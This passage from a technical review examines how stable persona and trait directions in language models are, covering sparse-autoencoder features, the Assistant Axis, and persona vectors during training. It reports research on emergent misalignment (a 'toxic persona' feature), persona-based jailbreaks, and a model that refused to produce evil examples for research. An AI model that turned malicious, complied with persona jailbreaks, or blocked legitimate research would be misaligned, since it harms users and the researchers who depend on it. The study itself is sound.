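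The relations among the traits hardly changed between the two runs, although the vectors themselves were not stable. The cosines between pairs of traits in one run correlated at 0.997 with those in the other. Factor analysis uses only these cosines, so it would give nearly the same result for the 40 traits in both runs. The arrangement therefore doesn't depend on the random start, but this comparison doesn't test whether it would hold for new descriptions, new prompts or another base model.

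### Do trained and prompted traits have the same arrangement?

The researchers also measured the 134 traits in activations. They gave the unmodified model each trait description as a system prompt, averaged its residual-stream activations over answers to 64 questions, and subtracted the average without a system prompt. These vectors resemble persona vectors, except that the baseline is the model's default behaviour instead of the opposite trait.

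A weight update and an activation vector have different coordinates, so their cosine is undefined. The persona-curvature wiki's *Activation-space analyses* instead compares the cosines between prompted traits' activation vectors with the cosines between trained traits' weight updates. The two sets of cosines correlated at 0.70 at layer 16, which the researchers had chosen in advance. Across layers, the correlation ranged from 0.52 at layer 0 to 0.78 at layer 19.

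They then described each trait by five coordinates in each space and used a Procrustes fit, which rotates one set of points to match the other as closely as possible. The fit explained 74 per cent of the variance using coordinates from the factors and 54 per cent using coordinates from the first five principal components. After they shuffled the traits, the fit using factor coordinates explained 4 per cent.

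A Procrustes fit allows any rotation, so turning the axes within the same five dimensions can't change the result. The gap between 74 and 54 per cent is therefore not evidence that oblimin found better axes. The factors must span somewhat different dimensions from the components, or weight them differently. The draft also reports that each weight factor correlated at 0.81 to 0.92 with its counterpart in the activations without any rotation. It doesn't explain whether the researchers extracted the activation factors separately or built them from the same combinations of traits. The second method would make agreement more likely.

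Activations with and without an adapter can be compared more directly, because both belong to the same space. The shift caused by training on a trait had a cosine similarity of 0.60 with the shift caused by prompting for the same trait, and 0.34 with the shifts caused by prompting for other traits. Training and prompting therefore move the activations in related directions, but more than half of this similarity also appears when the traits differ.

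The descriptions could explain much of the agreement. The same description of each trait guided the training data and served as the system prompt, so two traits with similar descriptions would end up close together in both spaces. For this reason, the wiki says that finding the Big Five in the prompted activations "is not a finding". This problem also arose in an earlier experiment with 100 traits. The persona-curvature wiki's *The 100-trait sweep on Qwen2.5-3B* reports that the weights did no better than the training text in the deciding test. The draft proposes a stronger test with independently written descriptions and new questions.

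## Do sparse autoencoders recover the same trait features each time?

Researchers use varimax or oblimin to choose a rotation after they have extracted the factors. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained from the start to describe each activation using only a few directions at a time, though it can have many more directions in total than an activation has coordinates. If sparsity determined a single best set of directions, and training always found it, SAE trait features wouldn't depend on a rotation rule.

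### How a sparsity penalty chooses directions

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation h into a long list of feature activations z, and a decoder, which rebuilds h from that list:

z = σ(Eh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

In the basic ReLU design, σ replaces negative values with zero. Each column of D is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts E, D, b and c on activations from a large body of text to minimise

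loss = |h − ĥ|² + λΣzᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on using many features at once. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, point out that halving every zᵢ and doubling every column of D leaves the reconstruction unchanged but halves the penalty. Developers prevent this by fixing the length of the columns or by weighting each zᵢ by its column's length. The TopK design needs no penalty, because it keeps only the k largest feature activations for each token and sets the rest to zero.

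Suppose every activation is either (1, 0), for kindness, or (0, 1), for diligence. With features along these two axes, each activation needs one feature at strength 1, so the penalty is 1. If the axes turn by 45 degrees, each activation needs two features at strength 0.71, and the penalty rises to 1.41. (The dictionary must then also contain the opposite of one direction, since feature strengths can't be negative.) Both dictionaries reconstruct the data perfectly, but the one with the original axes has a lower penalty.

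If the activations lie evenly around a circle, the average sparsity penalty is the same for every rotation of the feature directions. On a unit circle, with two perpendicular axes and their opposites as features, it is always 1.27. Thurstone described the same limit for rotated factors.

*Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) argues that the sparsity constraint makes SAEs well suited to capturing personality traits. This is plausible for a trait that appears in few texts but is strong in those, and less convincing for one such as warmth, which may be present to some degree in almost every answer.

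Even when the loss has a single best solution, training may not find it. PCA can be solved exactly, but an SAE starts from random weights and improves them step by step, and its loss has many local minima. Two runs that differ only in the random seed can therefore end with different features.

### How many features come back with a new seed?

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how often sparse autoencoders (SAEs) recover the same features. They trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 features each on one feedforward layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both.

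The features of an SAE have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose matched features between SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder vectors, and counted a feature as shared if both runs gave it the same partner, each with a cosine of at least 0.7. Only 42 per cent of features were shared. Among nine SAEs with different seeds, about 35 per cent of a typical SAE's features had no match in any of the other eight.

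In Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of about 131,000 features, 30 per cent of the features were shared. A cosine of 0.7 is a lenient standard, because it allows an angle of about 46 degrees and is below the 0.85 that psychologists require for a fair match between factors.

Larger dictionaries and higher values of k reduced the overlap in features across seeds, while longer training increased it. On GPT-2, ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty shared more features across seeds than TopK SAEs did. Earlier studies of smaller ReLU dictionaries had reported more than 90 per cent overlap.

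Features without a match could still be meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description predicted where the feature was active with a score of 0.87 out of 1. The closest feature in the other SAE responded to short fragments of words. A researcher who trained only that second SAE would have missed the country-name feature.

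### Which features come back?

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated the probability that each SAE feature reappears in another training run. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features each on GPT-2's layer 7 residual stream, changing only the starting weights. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a decoder vector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. They called a feature stable if at least 95 per cent of the other SAEs had a match and unstable if at most 5 per cent did.

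Gerasimov and colleagues found an average reappearance probability of about 0.75, far above Paulo and Belrose's 42 per cent for Pythia. The matching algorithm doesn't explain the gap, because Gerasimov and colleagues got nearly the same matches with one-to-one pairing. But they used a different model, a smaller dictionary and the residual stream, and compared only decoder vectors. A single stability figure for SAEs therefore means little without these details.

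Comparing designs on the same layer showed a trade-off:

| SAE design | Features active per token | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |

More training reduced instability only up to a point. With 10 billion tokens, about 8 per cent of the TopK features were still unstable.

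Gerasimov and colleagues compared stable and unstable features by deleting groups of each from the SAE's reconstruction and feeding the result back into GPT-2. They deleted four unstable features for every stable one because unstable features are active less often. Deleting the stable features still did much more damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's prediction of the next token.

Judging by their automatic descriptions, unstable features also tracked spelling more often than stable ones, which more often tracked constructions or meanings. The descriptions mentioned a "substring" for 39 per cent of unstable features and 11 per cent of stable ones, and used the word "phrase" for 4 per cent of unstable features and 32 per cent of stable ones.

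A feature with a good description may not be stable. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable, but many had descriptions that scored well.

### Stable subspaces with unstable features

Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features rarely reappear individually but lie in much the same region of activation space in every run. The leading directions computed from one SAE's unstable features accounted well for those of other SAEs. A classifier trained to recognise unstable features by their direction in one SAE worked almost as well on another.

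However, the region is large, with an effective dimension of about 60 to 65 per cent of GPT-2's 768 dimensions. A random subspace with 60 per cent of the dimensions would capture about 60 per cent of the variance of unrelated vectors, so some overlap will occur by chance. The overlap among the first few directions is better evidence than the overlap across the whole region.

SAEs can recover a subspace reliably without finding the same features in it each time. Gerasimov and colleagues showed this with artificial 32-dimensional activations, each made by adding up eight features from a known list of 100. Eighty of the features pointed in general directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed. The features in the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25, although the SAEs recovered the plane much better than chance.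 Because the 20 directions share only two dimensions, many different sets of features describe the data about equally well.

In the model, crowding is provably enough to cause instability. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove crowding causes all the instability in real language models.

### Can a different training method make SAEs agree?

Brzozowski and Chung attribute part of the instability to the loose constraint between each feature's encoder and decoder vectors. If one feature with encoder vector e and decoder vector d reconstructs an activation h = ad perfectly, its strength e·h must equal a, so e·d must equal 1. Standard training doesn't enforce this, and many features end up with e·d near zero. These features tended to have no close counterpart in another SAE.

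Aligned training imposes e·d = 1 on every feature. It learns an unrestricted vector u and computes the encoder vector as

e = u + [(1 − u·d) / |d|²] d

For example, if d = (1, 0) and u = (0.2, 0.5), then e = (1, 0.5). The formula changes only the component along d, here from 0.2 to 1.

In Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, aligned SAEs generally improved reconstruction at a given level of sparsity and had almost no dead features (features that never activate). In standard ReLU SAEs with 4,096 features, about 20 per cent were dead. In Gemma, with a dictionary of about 65,000 features, aligned SAEs from different seeds also agreed more closely than unaligned ones throughout training, as measured by the average cosine similarity between each feature and its nearest neighbour in the other SAE. Some of this gain may come from having fewer dead features, whose directions are unlikely to match across seeds,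 and an average can't show whether any particular kind of feature became more stable.

Brzozowski and Chung also dispute the stability of archetypal SAEs, a design that ties features to representative points in the training data. They claim that different runs agree because they all start from the same clusters, which k-means finds in the data. Their evidence is in a separate paper. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about a study that matched features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2. Every SAE in that collection began from the same random seed, whereas a test of stability needs independent starting points.

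Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from many sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and built a new dictionary from those that recurred most often. After brief further training, the new dictionary reconstructed activations about as well as a standard SAE. But agreement between runs doesn't show that the model uses those features. Varimax, for example, returns the same axes whenever it is given the same loadings, whether or not the model uses them.

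### The "toxic persona" feature

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* used an SAE to study why training GPT-4o on bad data from a narrow domain, such as insecure code or wrong advice about cars, can make it malicious in unrelated conversations. OpenAI's researchers trained a TopK SAE with 2.1 million features on activations from the base model's middle layer, then applied it to chat versions of GPT-4o before and after that training.

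They first ranked all 2.1 million features by how much their average activation rose on 44 test prompts, averaged over nine misaligned models, and kept 1,000 candidates. They then steered GPT-4o with each candidate and kept the ten that produced the most malicious answers while keeping incoherent answers to 10 per cent or less. The toxic persona feature, which came tenth in the first ranking, had the strongest effect. It is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters.

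Adding the feature's direction made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it made the misaligned models less malicious. The rise in the feature's activation also separated all the misaligned models in the main comparison from the aligned ones. The researchers chose the feature partly for its steering effect on the test prompts, so the measured effect there is probably somewhat exaggerated.

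In one study, a single misaligned model was enough to identify the most relevant features. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on one harmful dataset. But every comparison used the same SAE, so the study can't show whether a new one would contain those features.

Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm, including sarcastic advice, satire and sarcasm in fiction. Their directions are more similar to one another than the directions of random features are, but they aren't identical. Another SAE might divide sarcasm differently or split the toxic persona into several features.

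### Assistant and roleplay features

In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked for features that distinguish a model's default assistant from characters it plays and characters it writes about. They gave Gemma-3-4B 42,500 prompts. In some it answered as itself, in others as a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot or a dog, and in the rest it wrote a story. They read the features from existing JumpReLU SAEs with about 65,000 features at each of three layers.

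They first selected features active in at least 40 per cent of samples at a token between turns, or 60 per cent at the words "you" and "I". They discarded features that were equally common in every setting and, for the tokens between turns, those that disappeared when the instructions were reworded. They then steered with each remaining feature on 12 prompts and had a language model judge the answers. They kept only the features that had a consistent effect in at least two of six test conditions, which left 108, 225 and 196 features at the three layers.

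Fifteen of these made other characters behave like the assistant, for example by offering help or mentioning that they were an AI. One, which made the model validate the user's emotions, was active in at least 99.5 per cent of samples for the assistant and all four roleplay characters. Apart from one early feature about being artificial, the features for the assistant's traits and identity were almost never active in stories. Danilov and colleagues conclude that roleplay characters, unlike story characters, keep part of the assistant.

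They also found two features for what they call Immersive Simulation Mode. Adding them made answers more theatrical and literary, while subtracting them brought back the assistant's voice. Both features moved activations in the expected direction along a scale modelled on Lu and colleagues' Assistant Axis.

As a control, Danilov and colleagues steered with 50 random directions per layer. Between 40 and 72 per cent passed the steering test, so passing it means little by itself. None of the random directions that passed made characters behave like the assistant. If they did this as often as the selected features, there would be about 3.5 cases on average and about a 3 per cent chance of finding none. Most of this evidence comes from the earliest layer.

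The steering strengths were also fixed at plus and minus twice each feature's peak activation. A replication at another strength could give the same feature a different label. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, describe a feature in Qwen3-1.7B that is active when the model disclaims being human. Without steering, the model made such disclaimers in 87.5 per cent of answers to questions about its identity. With moderate positive steering it tended to adopt the voice of a contemplative philosopher instead, and with stronger steering the disclaimers disappeared.

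Danilov and colleagues repeated their study on Llama-3.1-8B with separately trained SAEs and again found assistant features that were common in roleplay and almost absent from stories. Immersion appeared mainly in one feature, which was never active for the assistant in single-turn conversations but was active in nearly all roleplay samples. The broad pattern therefore doesn't depend on one model or one set of SAEs. Because the model and the SAEs both changed, either could explain why the two studies differed in whether they found one immersion feature or two.

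### Do the general findings extend to trait features?

The persona studies used one SAE per layer of each model, so they don't show whether an SAE trained with another seed would recover the same features. *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026) likewise ranks personality features from a single ready-made SAE and steers with them. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen checked that their top features kept their rank when they resampled the model's answers, but this tests only the ranking within a fixed dictionary.

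The general results give reasons to expect both stability and instability in trait features. Trait features have broad meanings, and researchers often select them for strong effects on behaviour, so they resemble the stable features in GPT-2. But Gerasimov and colleagues averaged effects over ordinary text, where a toxic character may rarely appear, and they found that rare features were less stable. The toxic persona feature also comes from a very large TopK dictionary, and Paulo and Belrose found less overlap with larger dictionaries and with TopK. If "kind", "warm" and "generous" lie close together in a few dimensions, an SAE may divide them differently each time it is trained, as in the synthetic model.

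In that case, the space of related traits could be stable even if its SAE features weren't. A persona vector in that space could also be stable, because it is a difference in means and doesn't depend on how an SAE divides the space.

A direct test would train several SAEs on the same activations with independent seeds and repeat the whole feature selection in each. Researchers could then check whether the chosen feature returned, whether the top ten features spanned the same space, and whether steering had the same effect. A few seeds would give only a rough estimate of how often a feature returns. If it returned in all of five new SAEs, the result would rule out only return probabilities below about 0.55, at 95 per cent confidence. To show at the same confidence that the probability is at least 0.95, the feature would have to return in 59 out of 59 new SAEs.

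## Do the same axes appear in other models and at other stages of training?

Separately trained models have unrelated coordinates, so researchers compare their axes through the roles or traits that both models represent. In each model, they compute the cosine between the axis and every role vector, which gives one loading per role. They then correlate the two models' loadings.

| Role | Loading in model A | Loading in model B |
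|---|---|---|
| Consultant | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Teacher | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Bard | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| Ghost | −0.6 | −0.5 |

The correlation in this example is 0.98. The calculation works even if one model has twice as many coordinates as the other. A correlation of −0.98 would be just as good a match, because PCA doesn't determine which end of an axis is positive. The method is close to the congruence coefficient used in psychology, except that a correlation first subtracts the average of each list. The method tests relational stability, since it depends only on how the roles are arranged within each model.

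### A persona space in three models

Lu and colleagues made this comparison for Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Their paper appeared as a preprint in January 2026 and later at ICML, a machine-learning conference.

They worked with Claude Sonnet 4 to list 275 roles, including a gamer, an oracle and a hive, and had it write five system prompts for each. They also prepared 240 questions to use with every role, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work. Each model answered every question under every prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role. Each model also gave 1,200 answers as its default assistant, with either a neutral system prompt or none.

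GPT-4.1-mini sorted the answers into three groups: those where the model fully played the role, those where it showed some of the role's attributes but still identified as an AI, and those where it refused or ignored the role. A role got a separate vector for each of the first two groups in which it had at least ten answers, so "robot" could appear as both "fully robot" and "somewhat robot". This produced 448 vectors for Gemma, 463 for Qwen and 377 for Llama. Lu and colleagues subtracted each model's average role vector from its role vectors and ran PCA at the middle layer.

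For the same list of roles, it took 4 components to account for 70 per cent of the variance among role vectors in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. Lu and colleagues describe all three spaces as fairly low-dimensional, but Llama's required almost five times as many components as Gemma's. The components accounted for only 19 to 34 per cent of the variance in activations when the models answered ordinary chat messages. The rest probably reflects the content and syntax of the answers.

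### The first axis matches better than the later ones

Lu and colleagues then repeated the analysis with vectors for 240 traits, which they made by the persona-vector recipe. The correlations between models were:

| Axis | Roles: Qwen and Llama | Roles: Gemma and the others | Traits: Qwen and Llama | Traits: Gemma and the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | above 0.92 | above 0.92 | above 0.81 | 0.93 with Qwen, above 0.81 with Llama |
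| Second | 0.89 | below 0.61 | 0.86 | above 0.70 |
| Third | 0.56 | near 0 | 0.91 | above 0.72 |

The first role axis runs from fantastical characters, such as the bard, ghost and leviathan, to roles such as the evaluator, reviewer and consultant. The default assistant lies near the evaluator end, 3 per cent of the way in from the most extreme role. On each of the other nine components in the top ten, it lies at least 27 per cent of the way in. Lu and colleagues therefore interpret the first axis as similarity to the assistant.

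In Qwen and Llama, the second axis runs from collective beings, such as the swarm and hive, to individuals, such as the teenager and procrastinator. In Gemma, it runs from informal roles, such as the chef and bartender, to systematic ones, such as the theorist and synthesizer. At a correlation of 0.61, one set of loadings accounts for only 37 per cent of the variance in the other. Lu and colleagues put a question mark after every label they propose for the third role axis.

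Matching axes by rank can understate the agreement between models, because axes with close eigenvalues can rotate or swap order. If Gemma's second and third axes were Qwen's rotated by 45 degrees within the same plane, each would correlate with its counterpart at about 0.71. Such a rotation would lower both correlations equally, but Gemma's second axis correlates with another model's at up to about 0.6 and its third at about zero, which suggests that the planes themselves differ. A fuller test would try to predict each of Gemma's axes from several of Qwen's at once.

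The second and third axes agree better across models for traits than for roles, but the first can agree less well, at 0.81, which would fall just short of a fair match by the psychologists' convention. One end of the first trait axis has words such as "conscientious" and "calm" in all three models. The other end is closer to "edgy" and "mercurial" in Gemma and Qwen, and to "bitter" and "petty" in Llama. The trait spaces are also more compact than the role spaces, with 4, 4 and 7 components explaining 70 per cent of the variance. The second and third axes may match better because each trait vector is a difference between opposed prompts, which cancels whatever all instructions to play a character have in common, though Lu and colleagues didn't test this.

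Emotion vectors show a similar pattern. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that the two main axes among these vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 correspond to valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how intense or activated it is). Replications in open models have also found valence as the first axis, but not always arousal as the second.

### How much of the result comes from the list of roles?

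All three models received the same roles, prompts and questions, and the same judge filtered their answers. High correlations show that the models responded similarly to this material, but can't show that another list of roles would give the same axes.

For example, suppose a model represents roles by only two numbers, one for similarity to the assistant and one for whether the character is an individual or a collective. A list contains 20 roles at +2 or −2 on the first number and 6 roles at +3 or −3 on the second, with each group split equally between positive and negative values. The sums of squares are 20 × 4 = 80 and 6 × 9 = 54, so the first principal component is similarity to the assistant. If a researcher adds ten more roles at +3 or −3 on the second number, again split equally, its sum rises to 16 × 9 = 144 and the first component becomes individual against collective, even though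 the model hasn't changed. The first component would change in the same way for any other model that represents the roles like this, so the correlation between models would be 1 with either list.

The way Lu and colleagues filtered the answers may also strengthen the assistant axis. With 275 roles, at least 188 must have yielded two vectors to give a total of 463. The minimum is 173 for Gemma and 102 for Llama. The two vectors for a role differ mainly in whether the model still identified as an AI, so the data used for PCA, which finds the directions of greatest variance, contained that contrast many times. Repeating the analysis with only the fully role-playing vectors would show how much this matters.

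The trait analysis had no such split, and its first axis still separates traits expected of an assistant from traits that developers discourage. This is some evidence that the result doesn't depend on the paired vectors. But the calm and conscientious end of that axis is also the socially desirable end, so it may not represent the assistant in particular.

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their list of 275 roles is probably incomplete and may miss some dimensions of persona. They argue that the small number of components suggests they captured the important dimensions. That argument is weak, because a list with little variety would also need few components. A better check would compare, within one model, the axes from lists written separately by several people or models, or the axes from random halves of the 275 roles.

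### Why use a contrast vector instead of the first component?

Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as the average activation of the default assistant minus the average of the fully role-playing vectors, rather than as the first principal component. In the three main models, this contrast vector has a cosine similarity above 0.60 with the first component at every layer.

They recommend the contrast vector because the first component can represent something different in another model. In Llama 3.1 70B, a close relative of Llama 3.3 70B, the first component didn't clearly separate roles that resemble the assistant from the rest, and the default assistant didn't lie at either end. Similarity to the assistant therefore isn't always the main axis of persona space, even within one model family.

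The contrast vector solves a practical problem, but finding one in a new model isn't a replication, because subtracting one average from another always gives a vector. Researchers can test for replication by checking whether the vector accounts for much of the variation among roles and whether steering with it has the expected effect.

Steering away from the assistant made all three models more likely to take on another identity, but the kind of identity differed by model. Lu and colleagues tested this with 50 roles close to the assistant, such as a lawyer or debugger, and asked questions such as "Who are you?" Qwen tended to describe itself as human, with a birthplace and years of experience. Gemma more often took on nonhuman characters, and Llama took on human and nonhuman ones about equally often. At higher steering strengths, Gemma and Llama shifted to mystical, theatrical prose. Steering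 away from the assistant can therefore have different effects in two models even when their axes have nearly the same loadings across hundreds of roles.

Steering towards the assistant had a more consistent effect. Lu and colleagues used 1,100 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers by giving the model a compliant persona. Without steering, these prompts succeeded 65 to 89 per cent of the time, and steering towards the assistant reduced that rate significantly.

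They also developed a milder intervention called activation capping, which changes an activation h only if its projection onto the axis v falls below a threshold τ:

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

If the threshold is 5, the formula adds 2 units of v when the projection is 3 and nothing when it is 6. Capping at several neighbouring layers in Qwen and Llama reduced harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent without reducing overall performance on four tests of ability. Capping along the first component instead was less effective in both models, so the two directions aren't interchangeable even where they are similar.

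### Are the axes already present before a model becomes an assistant?

Post-training is the further training that turns a base model into a chat assistant. Because the chat model starts from the base model's weights, researchers can compare directions in the two models directly, using cosine similarity.

Lu and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 27B. They fed the chat model's answers to the base model, recorded the base model's activations and repeated the PCA. The first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the chat model. They conclude that the axes probably already exist in base models and come from pretraining text.

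But both models read the same texts, so the comparison shows only that they encode those texts in similar ways. A base model can represent the ghostly imagery in an answer, for example, without being able to produce the character. To show that the base model has the same persona space, researchers would need to have it write its own answers in character.

Lu and colleagues also report cosines above 0.99 between the base and chat vectors for every role. These cosines may be weak evidence of similarity, because each role vector is a mean activation, and mean activations share a large part across roles. Suppose every vector is the sum of a shared part of length 10 and a perpendicular role-specific part of length 1. Even if the role-specific parts in the two models were unrelated, the cosine would be 100/101, or 0.99. The cosines between principal components are more informative, because Lu and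 colleagues subtracted the average before running PCA.

Although the base and chat versions of the third component have a cosine of 0.83, their most extreme roles mostly differ. Of the five at each end, they share only the philosopher at one end and the tutor and instructor at the other.

A steering test avoids the problem of shared texts. Lu and colleagues took the Assistant Axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the base versions while they completed openings such as "My job is to". In both models, supportive and professional work, such as therapy and consulting, became more common in the completions, and religious or spiritual purposes became less common. In self-descriptions, agreeable traits became more common in both models, while extraverted and neurotic traits became less common in Gemma and traits related to openness became less common in Llama.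 The direction therefore has a related meaning before post-training, though not exactly the same one in both models.

### Persona vectors during pretraining

Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour at 17 points in the training of the base model OLMo-3-7B, from 4 billion to about 6 trillion tokens, using text that each checkpoint wrote itself. The first usable vectors came after 0.22 per cent of training, or about 13 billion tokens.

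The directions may have formed even earlier, but at the earliest checkpoints the model couldn't write coherent text that showed the traits, so the recipe had no answers to average. Steering towards evil reached its full effect by about 12 billion tokens, but steering towards humour still had little effect at the end of pretraining.

During training, the vectors' cosine with their final versions rose steadily from 0.3, and the largest changes between neighbouring checkpoints came early. Sampling error could account for part of the initial gap, because few answers passed the filter at early checkpoints. If 10 pairs survived at the first checkpoint and 72 at the last, and r, the noise ratio from the earlier formula, is 15, then two samples of an unchanging direction would have an expected cosine of only about 0.57. A measured cosine of 0.3 would then correspond to about 0.52 between the underlying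 directions. The direction would still have changed considerably, but less than the measured cosine suggests.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues added the early vectors to the model after each of three post-training stages to see how their effect changed. The first stage trains the model on sample answers, the second trains it on preferences between answers, and the third rewards answers that a program can check. After the first stage, only impoliteness had become harder to steer. The effects for evil and sycophancy fell after the second stage, and the third made little further difference. These results measure how strongly the model responds to a vector, so the direction could stay the same while its effect shrank.

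The researchers conclude that post-training keeps existing persona directions rather than creating new ones. Successful transfer supports the weaker claim that the early vector overlaps with some direction that still affects the trait. When the cosine between the early and final vectors is 0.3, the early vector is mostly orthogonal to the final one, so it may steer the chat model through a different direction.

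### The replication in Apertus-8B

Moskvoretskii and colleagues repeated the study on Apertus-8B, a multilingual model with different training data. Its earliest public checkpoint comes after 210 billion tokens, or 1.4 per cent of training, which is too late to confirm that trait vectors emerge as early as they do in OLMo. All four traits already had usable vectors at that checkpoint. These vectors changed less over the rest of training than OLMo's did, as expected given the later starting point.

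Vectors for sycophancy and impoliteness from early checkpoints mostly still steered the chat version of Apertus. Evil vectors from before 13 trillion tokens, about 87 per cent of the way through the base model's training, had almost no effect on it. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used a lower steering strength for evil than for the other two traits in this model, which may have hidden small effects, but later evil vectors worked at the same strength. Early evil vectors therefore largely failed to survive post-training in Apertus, although they did survive it in OLMo.

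The types of behaviour behind each trait were only partly the same in OLMo and Apertus. Sadism became more common in both models' evil answers as training progressed. A form of sycophancy in which the model avoids directly addressing a problematic view became rarer in OLMo but not in Apertus.

The study covers only four traits, so it can't show whether the main axes of persona space form early. The vectors for evil and impoliteness did move in parallel during OLMo's training, which hints at how traits relate to each other. Researchers could compare the axes themselves by repeating the extraction for a few hundred traits at each checkpoint.

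### An audit of 53 traits in two models

Models might also agree on which traits they show by default and which they show only when steered. Zeng and colleagues examined this in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, using 53 traits from four areas. They scored each trait from 0 to 100 without steering, then measured how much the score rose at the highest steering strength, averaged over several layers.

A trait counted as natural if it scored at least 70 without steering and rose by no more than 10 points with steering. A steerable trait started below 70 and rose by at least 10 points. A trait was intractable if its score started low and barely changed, or if the model didn't produce the examples needed to build a vector.

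| Area | Qwen3-8B: natural, steerable, intractable | gpt-oss-20b: natural, steerable, intractable |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician (17 traits) | 6, 10, 1 | 6, 10, 1 |
| General style and personality (19) | 3, 16, 0 | 7, 7, 4 |
| Primary-school teaching (8) | 6, 2, 0 | 7, 1, 0 |
| Carrying out tasks as an agent (9) | 9, 0, 0 | 9, 0, 0 |

The table omits evil for gpt-oss-20b, which refused to produce evil examples.

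The two models' results matched for all nine agent traits, such as being resourceful and goal-oriented, and the same six clinician traits, including empathy and trustworthiness, were natural in both. A psychologist who hadn't seen the results rated all six as desirable. None of the ten clinician traits that the psychologist rated as undesirable was natural in either model. The results differed most for general style and personality, the area closest to the Big Five. Steering easily changed several personality traits in Qwen3-8B but hardly changed them in gpt-oss-20b.

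Part of the agreement follows from the 100-point scale. A trait that scores 95 without steering can rise by only 5 points, so it will count as natural whether or not the model has a useful direction for it. The result for the agent traits therefore shows that both models already behave like competent assistants, but it is weak evidence about their activations. The classification also depends on the cut-off, since moving it from 10 points to 5 or 15 reclassified up to ten traits per model.

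Zeng and colleagues didn't compare their vectors with random or shuffled ones, so they can't tell how much of each rise was specific to the trait. They used gpt-oss-20b, one of the two models under study, as the judge. Its scores followed the same pattern as GPT-4.1-mini's on three traits in a third model, but it could still be biased when scoring its own answers. Zeng and colleagues also can't tell why the two models' profiles differ, because the models differ in size, developer and training.

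The audit includes one direct test of a vector in a related model. To get around the refusals, Zeng and colleagues extracted an evil vector from a version of gpt-oss-20b that someone had fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. Adding it to the original model raised the average evil score to 62 at the best layer and strength. Some refusals remained, appearing in the model's written reasoning before its answer. Like the early OLMo vectors, this one worked in a model with the same ancestry, so the result can't show whether evil directions correspond across unrelated models.

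### Does harmful fine-tuning leave fewer dimensions?

Further training could also change how many dimensions a persona space has. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, studied this in models that became broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. They propose that such training weakens a model's ability to distinguish between characters and also makes its default character worse.

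They gave three versions of Qwen3-235B short descriptions of 1,000 personas. One version was the original, one had trained on insecure code, and one had trained on matching secure code as a control. They recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt and measured the number of dimensions by the participation ratio:

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

Here λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal component. Three equal variances give a ratio of 3, while variances of 4, 4 and 2 give 100/36, or about 2.8. The ratio doesn't require a cut-off, unlike a count of the components needed to explain 70 per cent of the variance.

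At the final layer, the ratio was 10.5 per cent lower in the insecure version than in the original and about 3.5 per cent lower in the secure version, a gap of about 7 percentage points. Averaged across all 94 layers, the gap was only about half a percentage point. The effect is therefore concentrated near the model's output, whereas most work on trait directions uses middle layers.

Costa and Vicente trained each version only once. Their uncertainty intervals come from repeatedly choosing 800 of the 1,000 personas while keeping the three models fixed, so they don't include the variation between training runs. A 7-point gap at the last layer could reflect the insecure code or a chance difference between two runs.

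A lower ratio also doesn't necessarily mean the model has lost distinctions between personas. If the largest variance in the example grows from 4 to 8 and the others stay the same, the ratio falls from 2.8 to 2.3, even though no difference between personas has shrunk. The questionnaire results are compatible with such a change. In four model families, including this one, insecure training increased the differences between personas' average answers by an average of 70 per cent and moved answers towards the ends of the scale. Answers to the same question under the same persona also became less consistent, which fits the idea of collapse better, but secure training caused much of that change too.

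The participation ratio stays the same if the whole space rotates, so it can't show whether the axes changed. Two versions could have the same ratio with entirely different main axes, or different ratios with the same axes in the same order. All three versions come from one original model, so comparing their principal components directly would show whether the axes changed.

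## How well has the factor analysis of trait words replicated in people?

Psychologists have compared trait factors between groups of people since the 1960s, usually with traits taken from the dictionary. They do this because of the lexical hypothesis. *Effects of Variable Selection on the Factor Structure of Person Descriptors* (Saucier, 1997) states that the differences between people that matter most tend to become single words, and that the more important a difference is, the more fully a language tends to represent it. If this is right, a good sample of common trait words covers the main ways people differ, and psychologists don't have to decide beforehand what those are.

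### From the dictionary to five factors

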